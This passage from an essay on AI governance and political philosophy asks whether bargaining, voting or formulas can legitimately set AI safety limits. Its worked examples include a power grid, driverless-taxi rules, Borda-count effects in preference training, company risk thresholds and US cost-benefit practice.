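John Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an unconstrained bargain gives to each according to their "threat advantage", and Brian Barry developed the criticism in *Theories of Justice* (1989). In the grid example, suppose the company announces that without a deal it will neglect the old grid until deaths double to 24 a year, at no cost to itself. The residents' possible gain is now 20 lives a year. They would give up only 25% of that gain under a limit of nine deaths a year, while the company would still give up 30% of its own possible gain under a limit of six, so Gauthier's formula now selects nine. Three more people a year will die than under the original bargain, even though the company never carries out its threat.

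Gauthier replied with the Lockean proviso, a condition he adapted from John Locke that nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. Under this condition the company may not profit from the threat, so the disagreement point stays at 12 deaths and the limit at six. This is a good reply if we know what counts as worsening. Gauthier compared a person's situation with what it would have been without the other party. Without the company the residents might have no electricity, so the company could say that neglecting the grid merely gives them a smaller benefit. The company couldn't say this if a law already required it to maintain the grid, but then the law would settle what the company owes the residents, which the bargain was supposed to settle.

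The proviso also leaves differences in wealth and talent in place. Buchanan and Tullock claim that the harm is "only apparent and not real" if no payment could satisfy both the factory and its neighbors, even if organizing the payment cost nothing. By this test, the same smoke could be a real harm to a rich suburb but not to a village too poor to pay for a filter.

Another criticism concerns whether anyone has agreed at all. David Hume objected that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, and Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement. An aggregated specification is open to both objections. A survey can collect residents' real preferences, but a person who answers a question about acceptable risk has not accepted whatever limit the aggregation formula produces.

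The best reply is that Gauthier uses the imaginary contract as a thought experiment to show what rationality requires, and never meant it to bind people the way a signature does. T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) belongs to the rival tradition of contractualism, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. If the family living beside a substation could reasonably reject a limit, its average popularity doesn't justify imposing it on them. Under Scanlon's test, small gains to other people don't automatically outweigh one person's complaint, however many people gain.

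This reply strengthens justification by giving up the claim that authority comes from agreement. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. Likewise, even if every resident should accept a specification, the people who impose it may have had no right to decide.

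Bargains also leave out people whose cooperation nobody needs. A bargaining formula gives weight to people who can withhold something, and a small child or a patient on a home ventilator can withhold nothing that the grid company wants. Eva Kittay adds that a contract tends to give too little weight to the needs of those who care for dependents. Lawrence Becker answers that most disabled people can contribute if society makes reasonable accommodations, and that everyone could join a mutual insurance scheme for those who cannot. But healthy people know they are healthy, so it is hard to see why self-interest would make them pay equal premiums. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggest that people who depend on others contribute by building trust, which makes every agreement easier to enforce. Their argument includes more people, but it still makes protection depend on contribution.

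In practice, a trustee could bargain for the ventilator patients, or the formula could give them extra weight. Either would correct the result, but someone must appoint the trustee or set the weight. The patients had no bargaining power without these protections, so they can't have won them in the bargain, and the authority for the correction must come from outside the bargain.

Another problem arises after everyone has signed. Suppose that five years later the residents decide that six deaths a year is too many. If changing the agreement requires everyone's consent, the company can refuse, and it has more reason to refuse as it builds its business around the limit. New arrivals and people who were children at the time never agreed to anything. Contractarians can reply that sensible parties would include an expiry date or a right to reopen the talks. This helps, but the parties must also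 settle what happens between expiry and a new agreement. If the company may switch back to the old grid, it can threaten a return to the old death rate in every renegotiation. The contractarian argument also doesn't require such a clause. Hobbes, for example, thought life without government so terrible that people would rationally give a ruler their power permanently.

### An equal say that people can take back

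Under democratic authorization, authority is legitimate only if voters can revoke it. Voters have an equal say and hear public reasons for a rule, and they can also dismiss those who made the rule and change it without first persuading the company to give up its advantage.

Slater argues that people lose something important, their self-government, when an AI makes all policy, even if its decisions match what they want. He imagines Landru, an AI that learns the wishes of the whole population and designs laws accordingly. Its laws are better than those of politicians, and citizens eventually vote to let it make all policy. Slater argues that a people governs itself only if it is responsible for the main decisions that shape its life. It must therefore authorize them regularly and understand enough about them to answer for the consequences. One referendum on Landru does not meet these requirements.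 The public also cannot authorize policies whose reasons nobody can explain, although not every citizen has to follow the explanation personally.

An aggregation rule is a modest version of Landru, and it has a gap when judged by Slater's standard. "Six deaths a year minimizes the largest relative concession" accurately describes how the formula chose the limit, but it doesn't give a bereaved family a reason why six deaths were acceptable. A legislator could give them a reason, such as that a stricter limit would take money from hospitals. They might dispute it, and she could lose her seat if voters found it unconvincing.

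Slater doesn't say how often people must vote or how detailed each decision should be. His argument is also about the public governing itself as a group, which offers little to a resident who voted against the limit. Contractarians can press this point with a recurring example from *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, in which three road-repair projects compete for a fixed grant under majority rule. Any two can split the grant equally and leave the third with nothing. Similarly, two villages could vote for a specification under which the controller always cuts off the third village first. If the decision had to be unanimous, the third village would refuse or demand compensation.

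This is a serious objection to unlimited majority rule. But a veto also gives its holder power over other people. If one of the region's two million residents vetoes the voted specification, the old grid keeps running and five more people die each year than would under that specification. A unanimity rule protects people from losses caused by new decisions but not from losses caused by existing arrangements, so it favors whoever is content with the status quo. Christiano's limits on what a majority may do to a permanent minority would protect the third village without giving everyone else a veto.

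### A procedure that needs everyone's acceptance

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), from an ARIA-funded project, shows how unanimity could work as a procedure for approving AI systems. The procedure starts with a menu of possible configurations and looks for a lottery, which gives the probability of using each one. For example, an operator might send 90% of requests to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a safer one.

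Each stakeholder i assigns every option s a value uᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 and has a minimum standard τᵢ. If a lottery uses option s with probability x(s), the stakeholder accepts it when the average value, the sum of x(s)·uᵢ(s) over all options, is at least τᵢ. Stakeholders never report these numbers. They only accept or reject the lotteries put to them, and may judge each one against the system already in use. The paper gives an example with three stakeholders and three options:

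| Stakeholder | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Value of option 3 | Minimum standard | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option used alone falls below at least one person's minimum. A lottery that uses option 1 in 25% of cases, option 2 in 60% and option 3 in 15% meets all three people's minimums.

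The basic algorithm presents a lottery to each stakeholder in turn. When someone rejects it, the algorithm tests further lotteries on that person until it has located the exact boundary of what they accept. It then proposes a new lottery within every boundary found so far. The algorithm is guaranteed to end either with a lottery everyone accepts or with boundaries that contradict one another, which proves that no such lottery exists.

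The guarantee assumes that values and standards come in steps of a fixed size, such as 0.1. If people's real standards are finer, the lottery may fall short of someone's true minimum by up to two steps. In the worst case, the number of questions must also grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. That is manageable for a dozen review teams, but for two million residents it would mean questioning nearly everyone.

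Sometimes no acceptable lottery exists. If there are two options and each of two stakeholders insists on a different one at least 60% of the time, their demands add up to at least 120%. Choo and colleagues would respond by changing the menu, for example by adding safeguards or a safer operating mode. Their method can also identify a small group whose requirements conflict, with no more members than there are options. A developer could use this to look for a solution, but others could use it to decide whom to pressure. Meanwhile the existing system stays in place, and if that system is the old grid, the deaths it causes continue at the same rate.

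Choosing the lottery that the most people accept would avoid the deadlock. But Choo and colleagues prove that finding this lottery is NP-hard even when everyone's values and standards are public, so no known efficient method always finds it. This choice would also defeat the purpose of the procedure, because people who reject the lottery would still be bound by it.

The procedure shares several problems with bargaining. Suppose both people in the deadlocked example would accept a lottery that gave them their favorite option 40% of the time. An even split would satisfy them, but if each holds out for 60%, the algorithm will report that agreement is impossible. Buchanan and Tullock warned about this behavior, and Choo and colleagues leave it out of their model. Stakeholder 3 in the table receives only 0.32 because their minimum is only 0.3. If that minimum is low because they fare badly under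 the present system, the procedure treats their weak position as consent. Lotteries also work better for thousands of small decisions than for one large one. A household might accept a 10% chance of a dangerous specification beforehand but object strongly once the draw has selected it.

### Authorizing a bargain in advance

A legislature could combine the two approaches by passing a law that requires stakeholders to bargain over a specification and makes the result binding. The people would then have authorized the bargaining procedure that set the specification's number. Negotiated rulemaking, in which affected parties draft a regulation together, comes close to this in existing law.

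Buchanan and Tullock argue that people can have reason to consent to a procedure before knowing its results. Someone choosing a constitution cannot tell which future votes she will win, so she may agree to majority rule because she expects the time and effort it saves in reaching decisions to outweigh her losses when outvoted. People might therefore unanimously accept a rule that later produces decisions some of them oppose. Buchanan and Tullock concede in a note that sharp differences between people could prevent unanimity even at this stage. This is likely with safety specifications, because families beside a substation already know they will bear more of the risk than others.

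The combined view also reverses Buchanan and Tullock's scheme. They wanted unanimous agreement on the constitution and majority votes on decisions made under it, whereas here a majority in the legislature would authorize a unanimous bargain. A strict contractarian would say that a minority that never accepted the law has no more reason to accept what follows from it. Defenders of democratic authorization would answer that the minority had an equal say and can try to repeal the law.

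The limit's authority over people who disagree with it comes mainly from the legislature. If the company and a residents' association strike a bargain without any law, it may bind the two of them, but it doesn't bind a resident who never joined the association. If the legislature passes the law but tells an expert panel to choose the limit instead, the limit can still be legitimate on Rawls's account. The bargain gives those who took part a further reason to comply, and bargaining may lead to solutions that legislators would have missed.

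How much the legislature has authorized depends on how much it decided. In the grid example, the same formula selected six deaths a year with one disagreement point and nine with another. A law that prescribes the formula but lets the company choose the disagreement point hasn't authorized either number. Slater gives a related example of an employer who has told her assistant to decide a wide range of matters alone. The assistant doesn't wrong her by deciding, but she may still feel that she had no part in the decision. To avoid being left out in this way, legislators would have to name the parties and their trustees, fix the disagreement point, say what happens if the talks fail, and review the finished specification.

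Voters would also have to keep the power to change the limit. If the company could veto any later amendment because it had struck a valid bargain, the first legislature would have given away a power that later voters need. If a later legislature may reopen the limit, the company has less certainty and may offer less in the negotiations. Parliament could reduce this problem by compensating the company for investments it made in good faith, but the voters' representatives would again decide whether to do so.

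## Formal results on what an aggregation rule leaves open

Gauthier's formula gave the grid a different limit when only the disagreement point changed. Someone has to choose that point before applying the formula, and several other inputs also depend on human choices. The people who make these choices are accountable only if others can see them, demand reasons for them and have them changed. Writing a decision as a formula helps others see the choices, but it does much less to make anyone explain or change them.

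### Three rules for a driverless taxi

Suppose a city wants driverless taxis and must decide how cautiously they drive near pedestrians. A strict rule would make them slow to walking pace whenever someone stood near the curb, a lax rule would only hold them to the ordinary speed limit, and a middle rule would fall between the two. Three groups of equal size score each rule, and all three give having no driverless taxis a score of 0.

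| | Strict rule | Middle rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Operators | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Passengers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Nash product | 36 | 64 | 50 |

The Nash product is a bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. It multiplies the groups' gains over having no agreement, so the strict rule scores 6 × 2 × 3 = 36.

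A majority vote picks the lax rule, because operators and passengers both like it best. So does the highest sum, the method behind cost-benefit analysis. The Nash product and the highest minimum pick the middle rule. Each method has a respectable defense. Majority voting gives everyone an equal vote, and the highest sum counts every point equally, whoever gains it. The highest minimum protects the group that does worst, and the Nash product favors balanced gains, since one very low score pulls down the product. The scores don't show which of these the city should care about most.

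The strict rule wins if the pedestrians enjoy quiet streets that the taxis would spoil, so that having no taxis is worth 3 to them. They now gain 3 from the strict rule and 1 from the middle rule, and the lax rule is excluded because it would leave them worse off than having no taxis. The Nash product is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 for the strict rule and 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 for the middle rule.

If the city council bars the lax rule before anyone votes, then under the original scores majority voting, the highest sum, the Nash product and the highest minimum all pick the middle rule. An official could truthfully announce that four different methods agree, but they agree only because the council excluded the lax rule.

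### Choices that come before the formula

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) groups the early choices under standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot make these choices by consulting society's aggregate values, because there are no aggregate values until somebody has made the choices.

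At present the designers mostly work for AI companies. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of people typically make the consequential decisions in AI development. For a safety specification, the main choices are these:

| Choice | Who usually makes it today | How it could change the taxi rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | The developer or research team that recruits participants | Without the operators, the highest sum picks strict (9, against 8 and 6) |
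| Which options they compare | The developer's engineers | Near-copies of the middle rule can make it win a points vote |
| How preferences are scaled | Survey designers and engineers | Tripling the pedestrians' scores, because their lives are at stake, makes the highest sum pick strict (23, against 20 and 18) |
| Which aggregation rule applies | Engineers, often through their choice of training method | The highest sum picks lax and the Nash product picks middle |
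| Which threshold counts as safe | AI companies, in their own safety frameworks | A cap on injuries could exclude the lax rule in advance |
| How words become logic | Engineers, sometimes with the help of a language model | A narrow definition of "pedestrian" could leave out a child on a scooter |

Engineers can choose an aggregation rule without realizing it. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask paid annotators which of two answers is better, then fit a scoring model to thousands of these comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions the model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count favors answers that people prefer to a typical alternative, so it rewards broad acceptability and can rank bland answers above distinctive ones.

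The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. With three taxi rules, each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its last, and lax beats middle by 4 points to 3. If an engineer adds two near-copies of the middle rule, which every group ranks just below the original, there are five options, and a first choice is worth 4 points, a second 3, and so on down to none. The original middle rule now beats lax by 9 to 8. Halpern and his co-authors expect near-duplicates to be common in chatbot training, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

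Developers often simplify the data first by replacing each split of opinion with the majority's answer. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the taxi example, the Copeland rule picks lax with or without the extra versions. The simplification may therefore change which option wins, even when an engineer thinks she is only cleaning data.

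The scale matters partly because people can exaggerate. If the pedestrians claim that the strict rule is worth 12 to them instead of 6, its sum rises to 17 and it beats the lax rule. The operators then have a reason to exaggerate too. Choosing the units also involves judgment. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, noted that some people consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, though a formula that adds up days of disability treats them as equal.

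Translating a rule into logic can unintentionally change its meaning. For example, "Stop for pedestrians who are crossing" may or may not cover a woman with one foot off the curb. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning. One benchmark is weak evidence, and the figure may not hold for specifications that experts check by hand. But such mistranslations are often grammatically valid, so a verifier could prove that a taxi obeys the wrong rule.

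Baum and Slavkovik (2025) conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers cannot avoid moral commitments by asking the public and aggregating the answers. To show how much depends on the aggregation method, they describe a system that must either remove or keep the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it gets one favorable mark, for protecting children, and one unfavorable mark, for suppressing history. Keeping it gets two favorable marks and one unfavorable. If an option needs two favorable marks, the system is only allowed to keep the photograph. If one unfavorable mark is a veto, both options are forbidden.

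If the public supplied the marks, someone would still have to choose between these two rules. Baum and Slavkovik hold that the choice of method is itself a moral decision, so whoever makes it owes others a justification, but they do not reject aggregation for this reason.

### What Arrow proved

A better voting rule might seem to remove some of these choices. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what any such rule can do. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be, and he set three conditions:

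- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three. Designers must therefore give something up, and Baum and Slavkovik point out that what they should give up depends on the decision. Amartya Sen later found a related conflict when a rule must also leave each person some private matters to decide alone.

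Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the operators still like the lax rule best but now prefer strict to middle, because the middle rule requires expensive new sensors. The passengers now put middle first, then lax, then strict, and the pedestrians' ranking stays the same. One majority prefers strict to middle, another prefers middle to lax, and a third prefers lax to strict. If the council puts two rules to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the official who sets the order can choose the result without voting.

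Arrow's theorem covers methods that use rankings, not scores, so it doesn't show that every collective decision is arbitrary. Choosing the option with the highest total score can meet all three conditions, but only if a point means the same to pedestrians as to operators, and somebody must decide whether it does. Majority voting also produces no cycles if the options lie along a single line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. The middle person's ideal then beats every other option.

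A cap on how often accidents happen often fits this pattern. In the earlier plant example, the median was the regulator's limit of one serious accident in 100,000 years. If the operator exaggerates and asks for one in 100 years instead of one in 10,000, the median stays the same, but the average rises from about one in 27,000 years to one in 300. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based methods for setting thresholds because they limit the effect of such exaggeration.

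The median works only once people have agreed on what to measure. A city might limit deaths, injuries, near misses or the difference in risk between rich and poor districts. A real specification requires choosing the measures and their thresholds together, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on how to do this.

### Reasons that no majority holds

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied groups that vote on several logically connected statements. Suppose the three groups agree that the city should cap taxi speeds if faster taxis would either kill too many people or cost too much in compensation, but they disagree about which of these is true.

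| | Faster taxis would kill too many people | Faster taxis would cost too much in compensation | The city should cap speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passengers | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each group's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not, because two of the three groups want the cap and two of the three reject each reason for it. Taxis get a speed limit if the city votes on the cap, but not if it votes on the reasons and lets the conclusion follow from them.

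In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of judgments from each person, treat people alike, and decide every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement. No such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. A group can avoid the problem by relaxing one of the requirements, for example by voting only on the reasons, but somebody has to choose which requirement to relax.

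A specification may therefore rest on reasons that no majority holds. If a passenger misses a flight and asks why the taxi was so slow, the city cannot give a reason that most voters accepted. Ordinary legislation has the same weakness, since members of parliament often support a bill for different reasons. The lack of shared reasons can even be an advantage, because people with different values can agree on a limit without first settling their disagreement.

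The missing reason matters more when circumstances change. Suppose insurers begin to cover the compensation. The operators then lose their only reason to support the cap, so it no longer has a majority, but it will still apply to the taxis until somebody reopens the specification. If the record contains only the final vote, nobody can tell from it that the support has gone. Recording people's reasons as well as their votes would help.

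### Who sets the thresholds now

Companies set their own risk thresholds for the most capable AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they intended to define such thresholds too. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors, which gives those actors less power than a vote would.

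Many company thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. Raman and colleagues warn that these thresholds can imply an unstated risk tolerance. For example, a company that adds safeguards only once a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided has accepted whatever risk comes from models that can only help a skilled attacker.

The companies also disagree with one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compared their published rules on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depended on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's two thresholds depended on a model's abilities, so a model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for the danger. Anterola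 and colleagues worry that weaker thresholds at one company put pressure on the others to match them.

One proposal is a common minimum based on expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage per success. If there are 1,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, and the model accounts for $25 million of it.

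This formula has an advantage over a company's private judgment because a critic can replace any of the numbers and run it again. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative, and they explain that their baseline for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, includes spending on defense but leaves out stolen intellectual property. But the formula can't show whether an extra $25 million of damage is acceptable, or who may accept it on behalf of the victims.

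In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken the decision about how much risk is acceptable away from democratic institutions. They invoke Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. The principle is sound but hard to follow. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A recommendation leaves the decision to others only if they have the time, knowledge and power to reject it. When a company both recommends a threshold and applies it, nobody else has the chance to reject it.

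### Does a formula make anyone more accountable?

Supporters of formalization can point out that the alternative is often a hidden rule, as the Borda count was for many developers. Once researchers had identified it, others could criticize its sensitivity to near-duplicates and propose replacements. A committee that announces that a taxi is "safe enough" gives critics much less to examine. A written formula also lets anyone with the taxi scores check in a few minutes that the lax rule wins under two methods and loses under two others, and ask the city why it chose its method.

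Formal conditions can also serve as tests. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking how often people get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. They also suggest comparing a system's output with and without public input, since something has gone wrong if the public prefers the output produced without it. But passing a test can mean little. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, a standard condition that requires a rule to treat all participants alike.

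Critics correctly reply that most people can't read a formula, let alone rerun it. But most people can't read a tax code either, so they rely on lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians to tell them when something in it is unfair. Such intermediaries could do the same for specifications if they had access to the data and enough technical help, whereas publication without them mostly helps other experts. Bachmann and colleagues similarly suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public on technical questions.

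A harder problem is that experts frame the options. The council in the taxi example determined the result by barring one rule, and engineers can do the same by declaring a design unworkable. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily appeal to technical requirements to disregard public opinion. Formalization may make this worse, because people are less likely to challenge an exclusion that looks like an engineering decision.

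In *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, Staunæs objects that current approaches to AI turn democratic conflict into "parameter tuning inside someone else's apparatus". For example, residents who oppose driverless taxis altogether may only be able to choose a braking distance. This is a serious objection to any procedure that begins after the decision to deploy, but not to formalization itself. Staunæs answers it with another formal scheme, in which the people subject to an algorithm must be able to interrupt and reconfigure it.

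An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises a related concern, that collecting preferences and encoding rules treats democratic values as fixed, even though people constantly revise them. For example, laws now require seat belts and forbid businesses to turn customers away because of their race, but they once did not. The concern is strongest for general-purpose systems that take part in much of social life. It is weaker for a limit on taxi speeds, which covers less and which a city can revise if somebody has the power and the duty to do so.

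### Control over the inputs

The remedies must therefore deal with who controls the inputs. Bachmann and colleagues propose collective control at each stage of development. Before work begins, the people affected would decide whether to allow the system, what to measure it on and which thresholds it must meet. They would later have a say in the training data, the labels, the type of model, the training objectives and the values the system should follow. Once the system was finished, they would decide whether it had met the thresholds, and after its release they would help set the principles that guide its behavior. Each new use would need its own authorization.

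The proposal suggests a method suited to each kind of decision. The public might choose a short list of measures by a vote designed to represent minorities, and set each threshold by the median. For technical designs, experts would first remove those that wouldn't work, or the public could veto those it finds unacceptable. The proposal identifies where the public could have control, but Bachmann and colleagues have not tested it. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how people without technical training could form useful preferences. Holding a separate vote at every stage would also take up a great deal of people's time, so in practice representatives would have to make many of the decisions.

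The first of these decisions would answer Staunæs's objection by letting people refuse. In the taxi example, if having no taxis is worth 7 to the pedestrians, none of the three rules leaves them better off, and a bargain among the groups would fail. A procedure that fixes the value of having no taxis at 0 hides that possibility. No group should have an automatic veto, for the same reasons that count against unanimity, but whoever decides must be able to refuse.

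To deal with framing by experts, the elected body that approves the finished specification should also approve the list of participants, the options, the scales and the thresholds that go into it. Anyone who removes an option on technical grounds should have to defend that to independent experts. To make the rule readable, the city could publish it in ordinary language with test cases, such as the woman with one foot off the curb, and let residents check whether the formal version gives the answers they expect. If the two versions conflicted, the ordinary-language one should prevail until the engineers had corrected the formal one.

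The city should publish reruns with its decision, showing which taxi rule wins under other reasonable methods, weights and disagreement points, and explain why it preferred the ones it used. If the same rule won in most reruns, critics would have less reason to object to the method. If the winner changed, as it does here, the council would have to defend its choice on moral grounds and could not present it as the output of a formula.

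Somebody must still decide who sits on the body that approves the inputs. Bachmann and colleagues want such questions settled democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, but then somebody must appoint the council. This is Steingrüber and Baum's bootstrapping problem, and no theorem removes it. In practice, the chain of appointments usually ends with an existing legislature, which hears some people more than others but whose members face re-election.

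## The record of cost-benefit analysis and QALYs

Governments have used formulas for decades to decide which risks are worth reducing, and their experience shows who ends up controlling the inputs. Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on everything people would gain or lose from a proposed regulation, and favors it if the gains are larger. Health services often use another aggregation rule, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which gives a year of life more or less weight depending on the person's health.

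### Prices for risk and scores for health

Analysts use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with dollars. They estimate what people give up to avoid small risks of death, mostly from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs, and scale the answer up. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the implied value of a statistical life. The estimate doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

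That figure would determine whether the stricter limit in the grid example was worth eight million household-hours without power for each life saved. If a household would pay $1 to avoid an hour's power cut, each life saved costs $8 million and the stricter limit is worth it. At $1.50 an hour, each life saved costs $12 million and the limit is not worth it. The calculation uses people's own valuations, which is the main reason to think it respects them. But what people will pay depends on what they have. In a poor district where residents could spare only $300 for the same safety, the formula would put the value of a life at $3 million. US agencies avoid this by using one average for everybody, which is a moral decision about equality rather than a finding about what people would pay.

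QALYs are years of life multiplied by a health score, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. Ten extra years at a score of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs. To find the scores, researchers may ask members of the public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is six, the score is 0.6.

Suppose a drug costs £240,000 per patient and adds ten years of life. For patients who return to full health, it costs £24,000 per QALY. For patients with the same disease who also have a lasting disability scored at 0.6, it costs £40,000. A health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would find the drug good value only for the patients without the disability. Disabled people object that this makes their survival count for less because of a condition the drug is not meant to treat. The scores also come mostly from people without the disability, who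 tend to rate it worse than people who live with it do.

Defenders reply that the formula values treatments for disability because it scores life with a disability below 1. A therapy that raises someone's score from 0.6 to 1 for ten years earns 4 QALYs. If analysts scored every life at 1, the therapy would earn none, and a health service that relied on the formula would have no reason to buy it. One alternative uses the scores to value improvements in health but counts every added year as a full year. That removes the main objection, but it gives the same value to a drug that adds ten years in constant pain as to one that adds ten healthy years.

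### Why officials calculate

The US Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of federal flood projects, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed the estimated costs. Congress left it to the agencies to decide how to count benefits, chiefly the Army Corps of Engineers, which also built the projects.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that strict rules of calculation spread where officials are weak and outsiders distrust them, rather than because science has shown officials how to quantify. His example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. Railroads and electric utilities opposed the Corps's dams, and rival agencies wanted to build their own. A standard calculation helped the Corps's engineers answer the charge of favoritism. Porter contrasts them with French state engineers of the nineteenth century, who also calculated but belonged to a secure elite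 and relied far more on their own judgment. British actuaries similarly defended judgment in the 1850s, telling a parliamentary committee that no formula could replace a professional's view of whether an insurance company was sound.

This thesis helps explain the appeal of a verified specification, since few people will take an AI company's word that its system is safe. But it explains only why people in power adopt numbers, not whether the numbers deserve trust. The Corps still chose what to count as a benefit, and other agencies valued the same rivers differently. In 1950 a federal committee proposed common methods, but the agencies did not have to follow them.

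### Presidents and the American formula

*EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) traces the wider use of cost-benefit analysis to President Ronald Reagan. His 1981 executive order told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, so far as the law allowed. President Bill Clinton's 1993 replacement, which still applies, requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. It also tells agencies to consider fairness in who gains and who loses, and effects that are hard to quantify. Both presidents issued their orders without a vote in Congress and had the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which answers to the president, check the agencies' work.

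OMB's 2003 instructions for the analysis, Circular A-4, told agencies to discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year, which makes a benefit count for less the later it arrives. In November 2023, under President Joe Biden, OMB replaced them after public comment and peer review. The new circular cut the main rate to 2%. It also allowed agencies to give more weight to poorer people's gains, so that a dollar for someone on half the median income could count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone on the median.

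A rule that costs $500 million now and prevents $1 billion of harm in 30 years shows how much depends on the rate.

| Discount rate | Value today of preventing the harm | Do benefits exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 circular) | $131 million | No |
| 3% (2003 circular) | $412 million | No |
| 2% (2023 circular) | $552 million | Yes |

The new circular lasted less than 15 months. On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order requiring OMB's director to revoke the circular and bring back the 2003 version. That instruction was a single paragraph of the order, which also introduced a "ten-for-one rule" for cutting regulations. Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision. Under that order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory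 Review*, officials had set up ways to make public participation in rulemaking more representative.

A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the calculation, although the circular had not changed. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines used by power plants and data centers, the agency announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". The agency had often multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the local chemistry and how many people live nearby. It said it would resume putting dollar values on these benefits once it had enough confidence in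 its models.

Those weaknesses are real, but the EPA estimated the rule's costs even though they were uncertain too. The rule lets some large, efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than the old standard did, and the agency did not know how many of these turbines companies would build. It assumed two to four every five years and reported a net saving of $33.8 million to $87 million for the whole rule at the 3% rate. It described the extra pollution only in words, as a "disbenefit". Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, told Hirji that the EPA could have given a range for health effects too (*EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*).

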